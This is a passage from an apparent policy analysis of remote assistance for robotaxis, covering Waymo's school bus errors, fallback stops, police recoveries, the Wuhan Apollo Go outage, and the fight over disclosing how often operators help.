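Waymo's general defence is that it has a good record around school buses. Mauricio Peña, its chief safety officer, said in January that Waymo's cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses each week, that none of the incidents involved a collision, and that the company performs better than human drivers. He added that human drivers in Austin used to commit more than 10,000 school bus violations a year. Koopman disagrees, citing rough calculations that Waymo's cars commit such violations perhaps ten times as often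 as human drivers. Neither gives the number of encounters behind the comparison, and a count of human violations can't settle it, since people drive past far more school buses than Waymo's cars do. Neither claim shows whether the cars reject bad advice.

The companies could test how the software handles wrong advice by replaying recorded scenes, sending it a false "No", a false "Yes" or a path into a hazard, and counting how often it acted on the advice. They would need to report the results for false answers and bad paths separately, or a high success rate with cyclists could hide a low one with school buses. The test would also have to include correct advice, because software that ignored every operator would otherwise get a perfect score.

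A test with no failures proves more when it covers more scenes. If the software rejects bad advice in all of 300 independent scenes, testers can be 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time. Showing a failure rate below 0.1% with the same confidence would take about 3,000 scenes without a failure. Waymo says it checks with every software release that its cars refuse unsafe paths, but it has not published the number of scenes or the results. An outside tester should choose the scenes, since developers can otherwise tune the software to pass a familiar set. The tester could then repeat some of them on a closed course with a real bus, because a replay doesn't test whether the cameras can see the lights.

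### Understanding a scene in seconds

On East Oltorf Street, a driver in the car would have watched the bus slow down, switch on its lights and extend its stop arms. The agent joined later and could have rewound the video to see this, but that takes time, and Waymo assesses its agents partly on speed.

In Wolf and Diermeyer's experiment, participants needed more than a minute on average to guide a car along a short stretch of street. An operator can answer a yes-or-no question in seconds, but that is partly because they can do so without understanding the rest of the scene.

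The operator's workload depends heavily on how the software presents its request. In Colley and colleagues' roadworks experiment, novices found it easiest to choose a suggested path. The suggestions were usable, so participants who picked one without much thought did well. If one in 20 had led into a closed lane, the easiest method might have produced the most dangerous mistakes. A yes-or-no prompt carries the same risk because the operator can answer it with little effort.

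Neither experiment measured how often people misjudge a fact, such as whether a bus's lights are flashing. Expectations could affect such judgements. If most of the buses in queries from Waymo's cars are parked with their lights off, agents may get used to answering "No".

Waymo could test whether better wording reduces errors by showing its certified agents recordings of school buses whose signals are known. Half the agents would get the original prompt, and the other half would get separate questions about the lights and the stop arm. If the new wording reduced errors from 4% to 2%, the experiment would need about 1,140 answers for each wording to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Seventy agents could provide those answers by judging about 33 scenes each. The experiment should also limit the time for some answers to test whether time pressure causes mistakes.

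Even a low error rate could matter in a large fleet. If Waymo's cars asked about 1,000 school buses a week, agents who were right 99.9% of the time would still give about one wrong answer a week.

### Training, licences and overseas staff

All seven companies told the Senate that they train their operators, but they described different requirements and different responses to mistakes.

| Company | Driving licence | Training | After a mistake |
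|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | US | Coursework, shadowing, supervised practice | Investigates the cause and may change its tools or procedures |
| May Mobility | US | Multi-day course, simulation, then supervised work with live vehicles | Turns the event into a simulation and counsels the operator; may dismiss repeat offenders |
| Motional | US, with a few exceptions for physical disability | About 60 days in class, on a closed course and under supervision | Not described |
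| Nuro | US | Structured qualification programme | Not described |
| Tesla | US, held for at least three years | Classroom, time behind the wheel, simulated cases | Takes the operator off duty for coaching |
| Waymo | US or Philippine | Simulation, supervised live work and a test for each type of request | Withdraws certification until the operator has retrained |
| Zoox | Valid licence | Follows Californian rules, with more training when the tool or service area changes | Supervisors give immediate feedback |

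Waymo's training programme is among the most detailed. Its agents practise on recordings of real events, retrain every six months and must pass tests for colour blindness and spatial recognition, which both matter when judging a bus's red lights. TÜV SÜD, a certification company, audited the programme in 2025 and confirmed that it followed the industry's guidelines. But none of this shows how often agents answer correctly, and an agent who has passed every test can still misread an ambiguous question.

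Withdrawing an agent's certification helps only if the agent caused the mistake. If the prompt or the display misled the agent, the next agent may give the same wrong answer. Aurora's practice of looking for the cause before deciding what to change is better suited to such errors, as is May Mobility's practice of turning past mistakes into training simulations for other operators.

The Austin case has also become part of the argument over Waymo's overseas staff. Waymo's agents in the Philippines work in two cities, and outside vendors oversee them under Waymo's direct supervision. Agents need a Philippine driving licence, a clean record and upper-intermediate English. Waymo trains them in local US road rules but doesn't require a US licence. Senator Markey's office found no other company with a similar policy, and considers the policy an unnecessary risk because road rules differ between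 countries.

The objection is reasonable, since a Philippine licence doesn't show that its holder knows Texas school bus law. Waymo has to teach and test that knowledge itself. This may work better than relying on a US licence, which an agent could have earned 20 years ago without learning what oncoming drivers must do when a school bus stops on a road with a turn lane.

The office also asks whether the agent who answered "No" held a US licence. The agent was in Novi, Michigan, so overseas staffing can't explain the mistake. Under the requirements Waymo describes, an agent there would have held a US licence, but the NTSB has not confirmed that this one did. Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is loading children, so the agent should also have known the basic rule from ordinary driving.

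Waymo keeps its most complex work, including collision response, in the United States. When one of its cars struck a child in Santa Monica on 23 January, causing minor injuries, an agent in Novi called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. But a simple question can also be important. The school bus prompt needed a one-word answer, so a system that routes requests by difficulty might send it to any certified agent. Routing requests by the harm a wrong answer could do would send school bus questions to the most experienced staff.

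One mistake by an agent in Michigan doesn't show that agents in the Philippines are equally accurate. Waymo logs every interaction and audits samples, so it could compare its centres' error rates on the same types of request. It hasn't published such a comparison, and without one neither the company nor its critics can show how much an agent's location or licence matters.

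## When help does not come or does not suffice

The operator in the Austin school bus case gave a wrong answer. In other cases, nobody answers, or the advice is sound but the vehicle still can't get through. The vehicle then has a few fallbacks, most of which rely on the same sensors and software that failed to handle the situation.

### Choosing where to stop

| Fallback | What the ADS needs | How it can fail |
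|---|---|---|
| Drive on to a better place | Working sensors and an open road that it is allowed to use | The road ahead is closed or jammed |
| Pull over | A free space, a safe way into it, and knowledge of what must stay clear | It stops on a ramp or in front of a fire station |
| Stop in the lane | Brakes and hazard lights | It blocks an ambulance, or another driver runs into it |
| Wait for an answer | A working connection and a free operator | The queue is long |
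| Call for field recovery | A connection, or staff who notice that the vehicle has gone silent | The crew gets stuck in the jam behind the vehicle |

Companies say that when their vehicles lose contact, they respond in the ways listed in the upper rows of the table. In its letter to the Senate inquiry, Waymo wrote that its cars can keep driving until they find an appropriate place to pull over. Motional says its cars move to a safe position, or stay in one, and come to a controlled stop. Zoox says its vehicles pull over automatically. Tesla and May Mobility did not answer the senator's question about fallback plans, citing confidentiality.

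The software also needs a time limit for deciding that it has lost contact. In the Minneapolis tests, one disruption lasted more than 30 seconds. A two-second limit would make a car pull over repeatedly on an ordinary trip, but a two-minute limit could leave it driving without access to human help for that long. The longer limit usually does little harm, because an ADS needs no connection as long as nothing unusual happens.

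Stopping in the lane is the simplest fallback, but it does more harm the longer it lasts. Suppose that moving to the kerb when the car is unsure of its surroundings counts as 10 units of harm, and that blocking the lane adds 0.5 units a minute. The car should then stay where it is if an operator will answer within 20 minutes, and move if the wait will be longer. With an ambulance behind the car, blocking the lane might do 20 units of harm a minute, and the break-even wait would fall to 30 seconds. To choose well, the software therefore needs information on how long help will take and who is being held up, and it may have neither.

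Pulling over is also difficult, because the software has to find a gap, predict whether the car can reach it without hitting a cyclist, and recognise that it must not block a hydrant or a tram track. A car that has only lost its phone signal can do this as well as before, but one that has mistaken a closed lane for an open one may park there. If the main computer has failed, the car may only be able to brake.

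Driverless cars sometimes stop in bad places. Understanding AI's *Do driverless cars have a first responder problem?* counts at least 68 incidents in the San Francisco fire department's memos about Cruise and Waymo cars. In a few of them, a car parked in front of a fire station and trapped the engines inside. In Austin, several driverless cars pulled over during severe weather, as their developers intended, but partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp.

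### The argument against stopping

The Austin storm is one of 11 incidents in *When Stopping Fails*. The paper argues that the minimal risk condition rests on the assumption that a vehicle is less dangerous when it moves less. This holds only if everyone else can adapt to a stationary vehicle. Drivers on a wide road can go round it, but a fire engine in a narrow street may not be able to. The paper also cites San Francisco's complaint that robotaxis repeatedly stopped in travel lanes and held up buses and streetcars, and a food delivery robot that got in the way of a fire engine in Hollywood.

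The argument is sound, but the incidents support it unevenly. Four of the 11 concern vehicles that moved when they should have stayed still. One drove away from police during a stop, and others drove through emergency scenes and into downed wires. Five of the 11 come from a single hearing in the California State Assembly in April 2024. The paper describes its list as a small sample and attributes its size to the lack of a central reporting system. It gives no count of stops that prevented a crash, so it can't show that vehicles stop too readily overall. Its incidents are better evidence that driverless vehicles misunderstand people who direct traffic, whether the vehicle then stops or drives on.

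The dispute over whether a stop in a live lane counts as a minimal risk condition also affects how a system is classified. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith argues that a system is properly Level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits for remote assistance. A car that stopped in the middle of a junction might pass that test, so he has pushed for four years to add a "floor" to the definition.

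### Cars that police had to move

Shortly before 5 pm on 30 August 2025, a car caught fire beside Interstate 280 near Redwood City, California. According to The Almanac's *Officer steers wayward Waymo to safety after highway fire* (2025), the fire spread up a hillside and across the highway, closing it in both directions. Highway patrol officers escorted stranded southbound drivers the wrong way along the highway, back to an exit. A Waymo car was among the stranded vehicles.

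Remote assistance did not get the Waymo car out. Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026) reports that an officer drove it to a car park about 30 minutes after the call. The only way out was against the direction of traffic, which was probably the difficulty, since software that readily accepted such a path would be dangerous on an open road. An operator could have proposed the path, but under Waymo's design the ADS would still have had to accept it. The officers knew that nothing was coming because they had closed the road.

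Blasting News counts at least six occasions on which police or firefighters had to move a Waymo car during an emergency. In an older case, from 2024, a Waymo car failed to complete a U-turn on a San Francisco street and stopped Vice President Kamala Harris's motorcade. Police1 reports that officers drove the car away.

Another failed U-turn blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin on 1 March 2026. A Waymo car going to collect a passenger nearby was standing sideways across the street. Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos* reports that the ambulance had to reverse and take another route.

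Accounts differ on how the car left. Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026) described a bystander's video in which an officer speaks with Waymo staff over the car's intercom and, a minute or more later, the car moves into a parking garage. Two days later, Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reported that the officer had got in and driven it himself. The later account is probably right, since the car's departure would look much the same in a shaky video whether or not the officer was driving.

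Either way, a minute or so is a good result for remote assistance, but it was too slow for the ambulance, whose driver didn't wait to see whether the help would work.

It is hard to tell how common such cases are. Axios' *Austin shooting puts spotlight on Waymo* (2026) reports that Austin had received complaints about 172 incidents involving Waymo cars since July 2024 and classed 58 of them (33.7%) as safety issues. The city counts only what residents and its own departments report, and many of those incidents did not involve a stuck car.

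### After a collision

Choosing between stopping and moving is most difficult after a vehicle has hit someone. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her. The robotaxi stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. In its recall report that November, Cruise explained that the software had mistaken the crash for a side impact, after which the car was supposed to clear the lane.

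The car dragged her because it moved again after it had stopped. A cruder rule, to stay put after any collision, would have prevented this. *When Stopping Fails* includes this crash among its cases but attributes the extra harm to a sudden stop.

Remote staff had little chance of preventing this. Even at a walking pace of 3 mph, a car covers 20 feet in less than five seconds, and an operator needs about that long to open the video and understand it. Staff could summon an ambulance and tell the car to stay where it was, but that instruction helps only if the car hasn't already begun to move. The car therefore has to be designed to stay still long enough for staff to respond.

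A Waymo car stayed still after it struck a nine-year-old girl outside a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the girl ran into the road from between two queuing vehicles. The empty car, travelling at 17 mph, braked, hit her and stopped in its lane almost immediately. She got up and walked to the kerb. An agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the side of the road, where it stayed until the police came.

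The agent spoke to the emergency services and judged that the car could now move safely, neither of which the software could easily have done. The comparison with Cruise is limited, however, because the child was on her feet and in view of witnesses, while the woman in San Francisco was under the car, where its cameras could barely show her. An agent in the San Francisco case who looked only at the road ahead might have approved a move to the kerb.

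Waymo's letter to the Senate inquiry describes a less cautious design than its Santa Monica car seemed to follow. It says that a collision alert should reach operators in about 100 milliseconds, and that the ADS will pull over "with or without this confirmation". Pulling over without confirmation makes sense after a scraped bumper on a fast road, where the next car may be seconds away. After a collision with a pedestrian, pulling over could repeat Cruise's mistake unless the software reliably detects that someone is under the car. The NTSB's preliminary account doesn't explain why the Santa Monica car waited in its lane, and the letter doesn't mention a separate rule for pedestrians.

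A safer rule would depend on what the car had hit. After a possible collision with a person, the car would stay still until a human had checked around and beneath it, even if nobody answered its call for help. This would block a lane for some minutes. On a freeway it might be too dangerous, because the car's passengers would be sitting in front of fast traffic.

### When many cars stop at once

A central failure can leave a whole fleet without help at once. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped together on the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach and could not clear the road. A much larger stoppage hit Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, in Wuhan on the evening of 31 March 2026.

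Baidu's robotaxis in Wuhan began to stall at 8:57 pm, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) reports that police counted more than 100 stalled cars and blamed a "system malfunction". Some cars stopped in the middle lanes of elevated ring roads. Other vehicles hit a few of them, but police reported no injuries.

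One passenger saw a message on the screen that staff would arrive in five minutes. Nobody came, so the passenger pressed the SOS button, heard that staff were on their way, and eventually got out alone. A traffic officer quoted in The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* said that the doors would open, but that some passengers were afraid to get out in the heavy traffic and called the police.

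During the Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan, Lu Guanggu spent nearly two hours on a trip that usually takes 20 minutes. His car stopped on the Third Ring Road with lorries passing on both sides, and his video shows the car's phone line repeatedly cutting him off, according to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*. After about half an hour, a recorded message cited a "network issue". *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports that Baidu offered him free rides and two 20-yuan vouchers.

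Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost contact with Baidu's central system than suffered a fault in their driving software. In that case, he said, they should ideally have pulled over. Lu's account gives this view some support, because his car left the main carriageway once the SOS service had responded. This suggests that the car could drive all along and lacked only an instruction or permission. But this is one car, and according to the screen message in the other passenger's car, the driving system was at fault. By late July, neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed the cause, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026).

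The stoppage affected the whole industry, because Chinese regulators suspended new robotaxi licences in April and ordered a safety review, which they finished in late June. Apollo Go was accepting bookings in three Wuhan districts again by 3 August, according to a report by the technology desk of a Chinese news site (凤凰网科技, *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营*, 2026).

Backup control centres offer only partial protection against this kind of failure. If one of Waymo's four centres goes down, the company's software passes its work to another. This helps in a fire or a local power cut, but if the software that connects cars to operators fails, all four centres lose contact with the cars at once.

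The alternative is to let the cars carry on without help, and how well this works depends on how often they need it. Suppose 1,000 cars lose contact and each has to drive five miles to a depot. If a car meets a situation it can't resolve alone once every 100 miles on average, about 50 will get stuck on the way. If it happens once every five miles, about 630 will, and the company would do better to have them all park at the nearest safe kerb. Companies keep the rate of these situations confidential, so outsiders can't tell which plan would suit a given fleet.

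### Testing the proposals

*When Stopping Fails* calls for vehicles that can take direction from the people around them. It reviews four main ways to do this, and the cases above offer a rough test of each.

| Proposal | Fire on I-280 | Shooting in Austin | Stoppage in Wuhan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise officers' gestures | Yes, if an officer may overrule the ban on wrong-way driving | Only after an officer had arrived | No |
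| Follow spoken instructions | Yes, on the same condition | Perhaps, since the ambulance crew could have told it to move | Only if the car could act without the central system |
| Use live data on road closures | Little, because the fire closed the road with cars already on it | No | No |
| Improve remote guidance or driving | Yes, at low speed behind a police escort | Yes, if an operator had joined at once | Not if the connection had failed |

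The most encouraging result is in gesture recognition. *When Stopping Fails* cites a neural network that identified traffic controllers' signals almost 97% of the time and took about 0.6 seconds to decide. At 10 mph, a car moves less than three metres in that time. But the test used a fixed set of gestures in controlled conditions, without the smoke, darkness and partly hidden arms that a real emergency can involve. Even a car that has understood an officer can make a mistake when it loses sight of them, as shown by Waymo's November recall for intersections where a person directs traffic.

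The vehicle must also determine who has the authority to direct it. Anyone can buy a high-visibility jacket and wave a robotaxi into an alley, or tell it to pull over. The paper therefore proposes that the software estimate its confidence both in what a gesture means and in whether the person has authority, and use both estimates when it plans. This is sensible, but the software can still be confident and wrong.

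Software that follows spoken instructions is less mature. Researchers have trained models on datasets that pair sentences such as "pull over at the curb" with street scenes, but mostly in simulated or limited settings. A command can also be incomplete. A paramedic who says only "move back" hasn't told the car how far to go, or that a second ambulance is arriving behind it. Still, unlike a remote operator, speech software on the vehicle needs no connection.

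The paper's example of live road data is a US government project that publishes work zone data in a standard format. Coverage is patchy because each local agency has to take part. The feed suits planned construction, so it might have helped with Waymo's freeway closures. But a fire or a shooting won't appear in it during the first few minutes.

Remote driving would probably have solved the problem on I-280 sooner than a 30-minute wait for an officer. But it requires a good connection and a free operator for each vehicle, so it is the remedy most likely to be missing when many vehicles need it. For the North Beach stoppage, the paper suggests a simpler remedy, that failing cars should pull over to a safe area before they stop. What happened in Wuhan strongly supports this suggestion. A car doesn't need to understand human speech or gestures to pull over, but it must still be able to park when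 it loses contact with its company.

### Recovery crews and who pays

When nothing else works, someone has to go to the vehicle. Waymo has its own roadside staff and a network of local towing partners. Motional may send nearby field staff if its agents can't resolve a problem remotely.

Stopped cars can queue for recovery crews just as they do for remote operators. If 100 cars stop and 20 crews each need 30 minutes per car, including the drive through the traffic jam, the last car will wait two and a half hours. Crews also have to be nearby. A remote agent can help a car in Phoenix and then one in Miami, but every new city needs its own crews. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo's expansion has reached 15 US cities and is continuing.

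Police officers and firefighters are often closer. To move a Waymo car, they disengage its driving system, get in and drive. They may want to speak to the company first, and officers in San Francisco have had to put their heads inside the car to do so. Nicole Jones, an assistant police chief there, told federal regulators that her department wants microphones on the outside of the cars, according to *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse*. Microphones would be a cheap improvement and would especially help an officer who also needs to watch a fire or a crowd.

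Manual control worked in both Redwood City and Austin after the software got stuck, and the officer could see and hear the whole scene. But an officer can't drive away Zoox's purpose-built robotaxi, which has no steering wheel.

City officials and Waymo disagree about how often public employees should have to move the company's cars. Mary Ellen Carroll, San Francisco's emergency management director, told the city's March hearing that responders were becoming "a default roadside assistance for these vehicles", which she considered untenable. Waymo pointed out that it had helped train 1,000 first responders in the city. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood replied that this sounded like a plan to have them keep doing the job, but do it better. According to Futurism, Waymo says that first responders asked for the ability to move its cars and that it wants them to do so as little as possible.

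Both sides have a point, but the company saves money when public staff move its cars. Suppose a recovery crew costs $80 an hour. Keeping one on call day and night costs about $13,400 a week, or $2,700 per recovery if five cars get stuck that week. An officer who moves a car costs the company nothing unless the city sends a bill. A company that counts only its own expenses will therefore employ too few crews, even if it would prefer not to trouble the police. Charging the company for each car that public staff have to move would partly correct this, but no charge can make up for an ambulance that arrives late.

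Emergency services may also have to step in when the car is working properly. A taxi driver can usually wake a sleeping passenger by turning round and shouting. A remote operator can speak through the car's speakers but can't shake the passenger awake, and company rules often require a call to 911 if the passenger doesn't respond. Transport Topics' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls* reports 99 such calls in Waymo's first nine months in Austin, about one every three days. If the operator can't tell what is wrong, dispatchers there treat the call as a possible heart attack.

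Open doors are a smaller problem that remote operators also can't fix. If a passenger leaves one open, the robotaxi can't drive away until someone shuts it by hand. Waymo has arranged for DoorDash delivery workers to go and do this.

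## Rules, audits and the dispute over disclosure

Companies keep most of their figures on remote help confidential. On 3 February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts sent 14 questions to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. Eleven of the questions were about how each company's remote assistance works. In one of these, question 1(c), he asked how many sessions there were per mile or per trip, and what share of them led a human to change the vehicle's plan.

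All seven companies replied by 26 March, and the senator's staff sent follow-up questions. The companies described their operators' licences, shifts and training, and some gave latency figures. But the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reports that none would disclose how often its vehicles receive help. Tesla's letter skips question 1(c), and Zoox doesn't mention the frequency. The companies were free to leave questions out because a single senator's letter has no legal force.

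### The companies' reasons

May Mobility, Tesla and Waymo say they cannot answer fully without revealing trade secrets. Waymo wrote in its letter that the data requested in 1(c) would give competitors insight into its engineering progress, growth plans and customer service. This is plausible for detailed figures, since a table of requests by city and hour would show a rival which streets are hard for Waymo's software and where it is improving fastest. A single national rate, published with a six-month delay, would reveal much less. Cruise's chief executive published a figure of this kind in 2023.

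Waymo also objected to putting the data in a letter that others might publish "without legal assurance of proper protections". Aurora offered a private briefing, and Tesla offered to discuss other channels. These offers suggest a compromise in which a regulator receives the detailed figures in confidence and publishes only totals. The regulator could then check safety, but the public would have to trust its judgement.

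Nuro argued that disclosing specific details could create security vulnerabilities or compromise privacy. This is a good reason to withhold a diagram of the login system, but it is hard to see how an attacker could use a count of help requests.

May Mobility made a stronger argument that companies don't measure requests in a standard way, so a comparison could mislead. Motional, for example, wrote in its own reply that it "does not utilize Remote Assistance Operators" and instead uses "Remote Vehicle Assistance", whose agents approve plans and suggest paths. Motional could therefore answer zero on a form that asked for the number of sessions with remote assistance operators.

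Published definitions of remote assistance differ on which requests count. SAE International's J3016 limits it to situations that the automated driving system "cannot manage". Waymo's cars also request help when they could confidently proceed, and on a literal reading those requests wouldn't count. The AMERICA DRIVES Act, a bill on driverless trucks (Office of Representative Fong, 2025), uses most of the J3016 definition but replaces those words with a situation "where remote assistance could provide clarity", which would include those requests. Two companies with identical logs could therefore publish very different rates of remote assistance, one using the J3016 definition and the other using the bill's.

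Standards also disagree about what counts as remote driving. Shi and colleagues note that J3016 lets a "remote" driver sit inside the vehicle, as long as that person isn't in the driver's seat and doesn't use the built-in controls. Other bodies, including the British standards organisation BSI, require the remote driver to be outside. An employee who steered a robotaxi from the back seat with a handheld controller would be a remote driver under J3016 but not under BSI's definition.

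For years California published each company's number of "disengagements", in which a test driver took over or the software handed back control. Companies had different rules for which takeovers to report and tested on different roads, so the rankings newspapers made from the numbers were little help in judging whose software was better.

Waymo's last objection is that its cars resolve most requests themselves. That is a good reason not to rely on the raw number of requests alone, but it doesn't justify withholding the number that an agent answered, which is in the same logs.

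### Why critics want the rate

Senator Markey's office argues that companies market their vehicles as autonomous, so the public should know how much they rely on people. It is most concerned about Tesla, because Tesla's remote operators can drive the car. It also argues that standards should be stricter for a vehicle with nobody on board than for one with a human backup behind the wheel. A fair comparison of how often vehicles need remote help would have to separate these two groups, since a backup driver can resolve a problem before a remote operator gets involved.

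The office also argues that if a car pulls over because it has lost its connection to an operator, it must rely on timely information from one. Motional offers a different explanation in its letter, saying that it brings its cars to a safe state "out of an abundance of caution" and to keep track of its fleet. Both can be true, because a company that stops its cars whenever they lose contact has made access to a human a condition of service, even though a car might go a thousand miles without using that access.

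Philip Koopman thinks poor operational management caused the trouble during the San Francisco power cut, which gives a different reason for disclosure. If he is right, the control room helps keep the service safe, and regulators need to know how close it is to its limit on an ordinary day.

Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former adviser to NHTSA, and her co-authors have warned against sudden remote takeovers at high speed. The circumstances of each request for help therefore matter as much as the total. One request from a car traveling at 65 mph could be more dangerous than a hundred from parked cars.

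The strongest reason for wanting to know how often agents answer requests from cars is that it determines how much harm a given error rate can do. Waymo's cars drive about 4 million miles a week. If agents gave one answer every 100 miles and 0.1% of answers were wrong, they would give about 40 wrong answers a week. At one answer every 5 miles, they would give about 800. Waymo's published staffing figures are consistent with both frequencies, so an outsider can't tell which is closer to the truth.

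### What a request rate would show

The table compares two invented companies over 1,000 driverless miles each.

| Per 1,000 miles | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent | 100 | 10 |
| Resolved by the vehicle before anyone answers | 95 | 0 |
| Answered by a person | 5 | 10 |
| Answers that changed the vehicle's plan | 1 | 4 |

Company A's vehicles look ten times as dependent on people as Company B's when measured by requests alone, but half as dependent when measured by answers and a quarter as dependent when measured by changed plans. Question 1(c) covered both the sessions and the proportion that changed the plan, so a full answer would have avoided much of the confusion.

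None of these rows measures safety directly. They omit mistakes a vehicle makes without requesting help, such as driving into a closed lane that its software classified as open. Company B might have the lower request rate because its software is better, or because its software fails to request help when it should.

Publishing only the first row could even make driving more dangerous. A company that wanted to improve its ranking could set its vehicles to request help only at a higher level of uncertainty. Requests would fall at once, and the extra mistakes would show up later, if at all. A useful report therefore has to include what happened when vehicles did not request help. The following fields are a proposal, not an existing form.

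| Field | How to count it | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Driverless miles on city streets and on freeways, with miles under a safety driver listed separately | The basis for every rate |
| Requests | Every message asking a person for information, approval or a path, with cabin checks and passenger calls listed separately | How often the ADS seeks help with driving |
| Results | Resolved by the vehicle, confirmed its plan, changed its plan, refused by the onboard check, or never answered | How much the driving depends on people |
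| Response time | Median, slowest 1% and longest, including time in the queue | Whether the control room copes with surges |
| Wrong answers | Errors that outside reviewers find in a random sample of sessions | How reliable the advice is |
| Remote driving | Miles, highest speed and collisions | How much risk comes from direct control |
| Blocked lanes | Stops of over two minutes in a live lane, and recoveries by company crews or the police | What failed help costs other people |
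| Missed requests | Known violations and near-misses, and whether the vehicle had asked for help | How often the ADS fails to notice its own mistake |

Disclosures of response times should include the slowest answers as well as an average. If agents gave 40,000 answers in a week and 500 of them took over ten minutes during a power cut, the median would barely change. But those 500 are 1.25% of the total, so the response time for the slowest 1% would be over ten minutes.

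Cases where a vehicle should have asked for help but didn't are the hardest to count because the vehicle doesn't detect them. A company would have to collect them from traffic citations, police reports, complaints and bus cameras. The total would always be too low, and it would be higher in cities like Austin, where cameras on school buses would catch more of them. Even so, it would be useful to know whether the car had asked for help before each known violation, because the public record leaves this unclear for nearly all of Waymo's construction zone and school bus cases.

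Shi and colleagues propose a test based on where the operator's input enters the vehicle's software. It would make the fields comparable even if companies use different names for their sessions. A company's logs should already record where the input enters.

### What the best practice and the audit cover

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group linked to SAE International, published its best practice for remote assistance in 2023. Interiano writes that Aurora, a member, "led the charge" to create clear definitions for it. According to his summary, remote assistance may supply information or advice but may not perform safety-critical functions such as the dynamic driving task, and the automated driving system alone decides how to carry out a suggestion safely. The document also covers how to train operators and respond to events that trigger a request.

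The best practice is voluntary. The companies had good reason to write it, since they knew more about the work than any regulator did in 2023. But a group of companies is unlikely to adopt a limit that one of its members can't meet. Neither Aurora's nor Waymo's description of the document mentions a maximum response time, a minimum accuracy or a duty to publish results.

TÜV SÜD audited Waymo against this best practice in 2025. In its letter, Waymo says the auditors checked whether staff followed its internal safety processes and quality standards, and assessed how robust its training was. They spent several days at one of its remote assistance centres watching training and daily operations. They also examined cybersecurity and whether the agents' work met the definition of remote assistance rather than remote driving. TÜV SÜD found that Waymo's policies and practices followed the best practice.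 Waymo believes it was the first company to undergo such an audit.

The audit's check on remote driving is valuable because outsiders can't otherwise verify what agents are able to do. It's not clear how the auditors treated Waymo's tool for moving a car onto a freeway shoulder, which is close to the boundary between remote assistance and remote driving. Waymo's letter doesn't connect the tool with the audit.

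An audit of procedures can establish that a company does what its manuals require, but it doesn't measure how often agents make mistakes. Two control rooms could pass the same audit because every agent in both had passed the tests and retrained every six months. Yet agents in one might misread one scene in 1,000, while those in the other misread one in 50, perhaps because of a confusing prompt. The agent gave the wrong answer about the Austin school bus in January 2026, after the audit year had ended. That mistake alone doesn't show that the auditors were careless, because agents in even a well-run control room will make some mistakes.

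An auditor could measure outcomes from Waymo's existing session logs. They would draw sessions at random, hide the agent's answer and have two reviewers answer the same question from the full recording. If the reviewers disagreed with the agent, a third would decide who was right. Because the reviewers would know what happened next and the agent didn't, they should record separately whether the answer was wrong and whether the agent could have known. The share of wrong answers would measure the risk to the public, and the share of those that the agent could have known were wrong would help the company decide whether to retrain the agent or change the display.

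Waymo prefers to be judged on crashes. It told the Senate that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers in the same areas. In CBS News' *Tesla and Waymo executives defend the safety of self-driving cars*, its chief safety officer claims that its cars are 12 times less likely to injure a pedestrian in a collision. These comparisons come from the company, but they concern outcomes, which pedestrians have more reason to care about than how often the cars request remote help.

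A crash record covers the software and the remote staff together, so it is appropriate for judging the service as it runs today. But it can't be used to predict what would happen if the company halved its remote staff per vehicle, or how the cars would behave if hundreds requested help at once. It also leaves out delays to emergency crews, such as those during the power cut.

### Federal law in the United States

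NHTSA's Standing General Order, first issued in 2021, requires companies to report most crashes that involve an ADS. The reports include a written account, and Waymo and Zoox say they don't ask the agency to keep theirs confidential. Zoox adds that its reports would state whether a remote operator had played any role. The public learned from such written accounts that remote operators had been driving in the Tesla crashes in Austin. But the order doesn't require companies to report a wrong answer from a remote worker if it causes no crash, such as the one about the Austin school bus.

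No federal standard governs remote assistance, according to Senator Markey's office. The one exception is Zoox, which operates under an NHTSA exemption for demonstrating its purpose-built vehicles. Zoox says in its letter that the exemption expressly permits remote guidance and sets training and reporting requirements. The agency could presumably write similar conditions into other exemptions, but a robotaxi based on an ordinary car, like Waymo's, may not need an exemption.

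The most detailed proposal in Congress is for trucks and is part of the BUILD America 250 Act, a $580 billion highway bill that a House committee approved on 22 May 2026. According to *The BUILD America 250 Act*, a summary by the law firm Sidley, the bill's driverless vehicle rules would cover commercial vehicles of at least 10,001 pounds and those that carry large numbers of passengers or hazardous materials. Remote drivers and remote assistants would need a licence to operate a commercial vehicle and would have to work in the United States. The federal limits on truckers' working hours would also apply to some of them.

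These rules would change Aurora's control rooms. Aurora asks its operators for an ordinary driving licence, so those who hadn't driven its trucks before might have to qualify for a commercial one. Its 12-hour shifts could also be a problem if time at the desk counted as driving, because truckers may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour working day.

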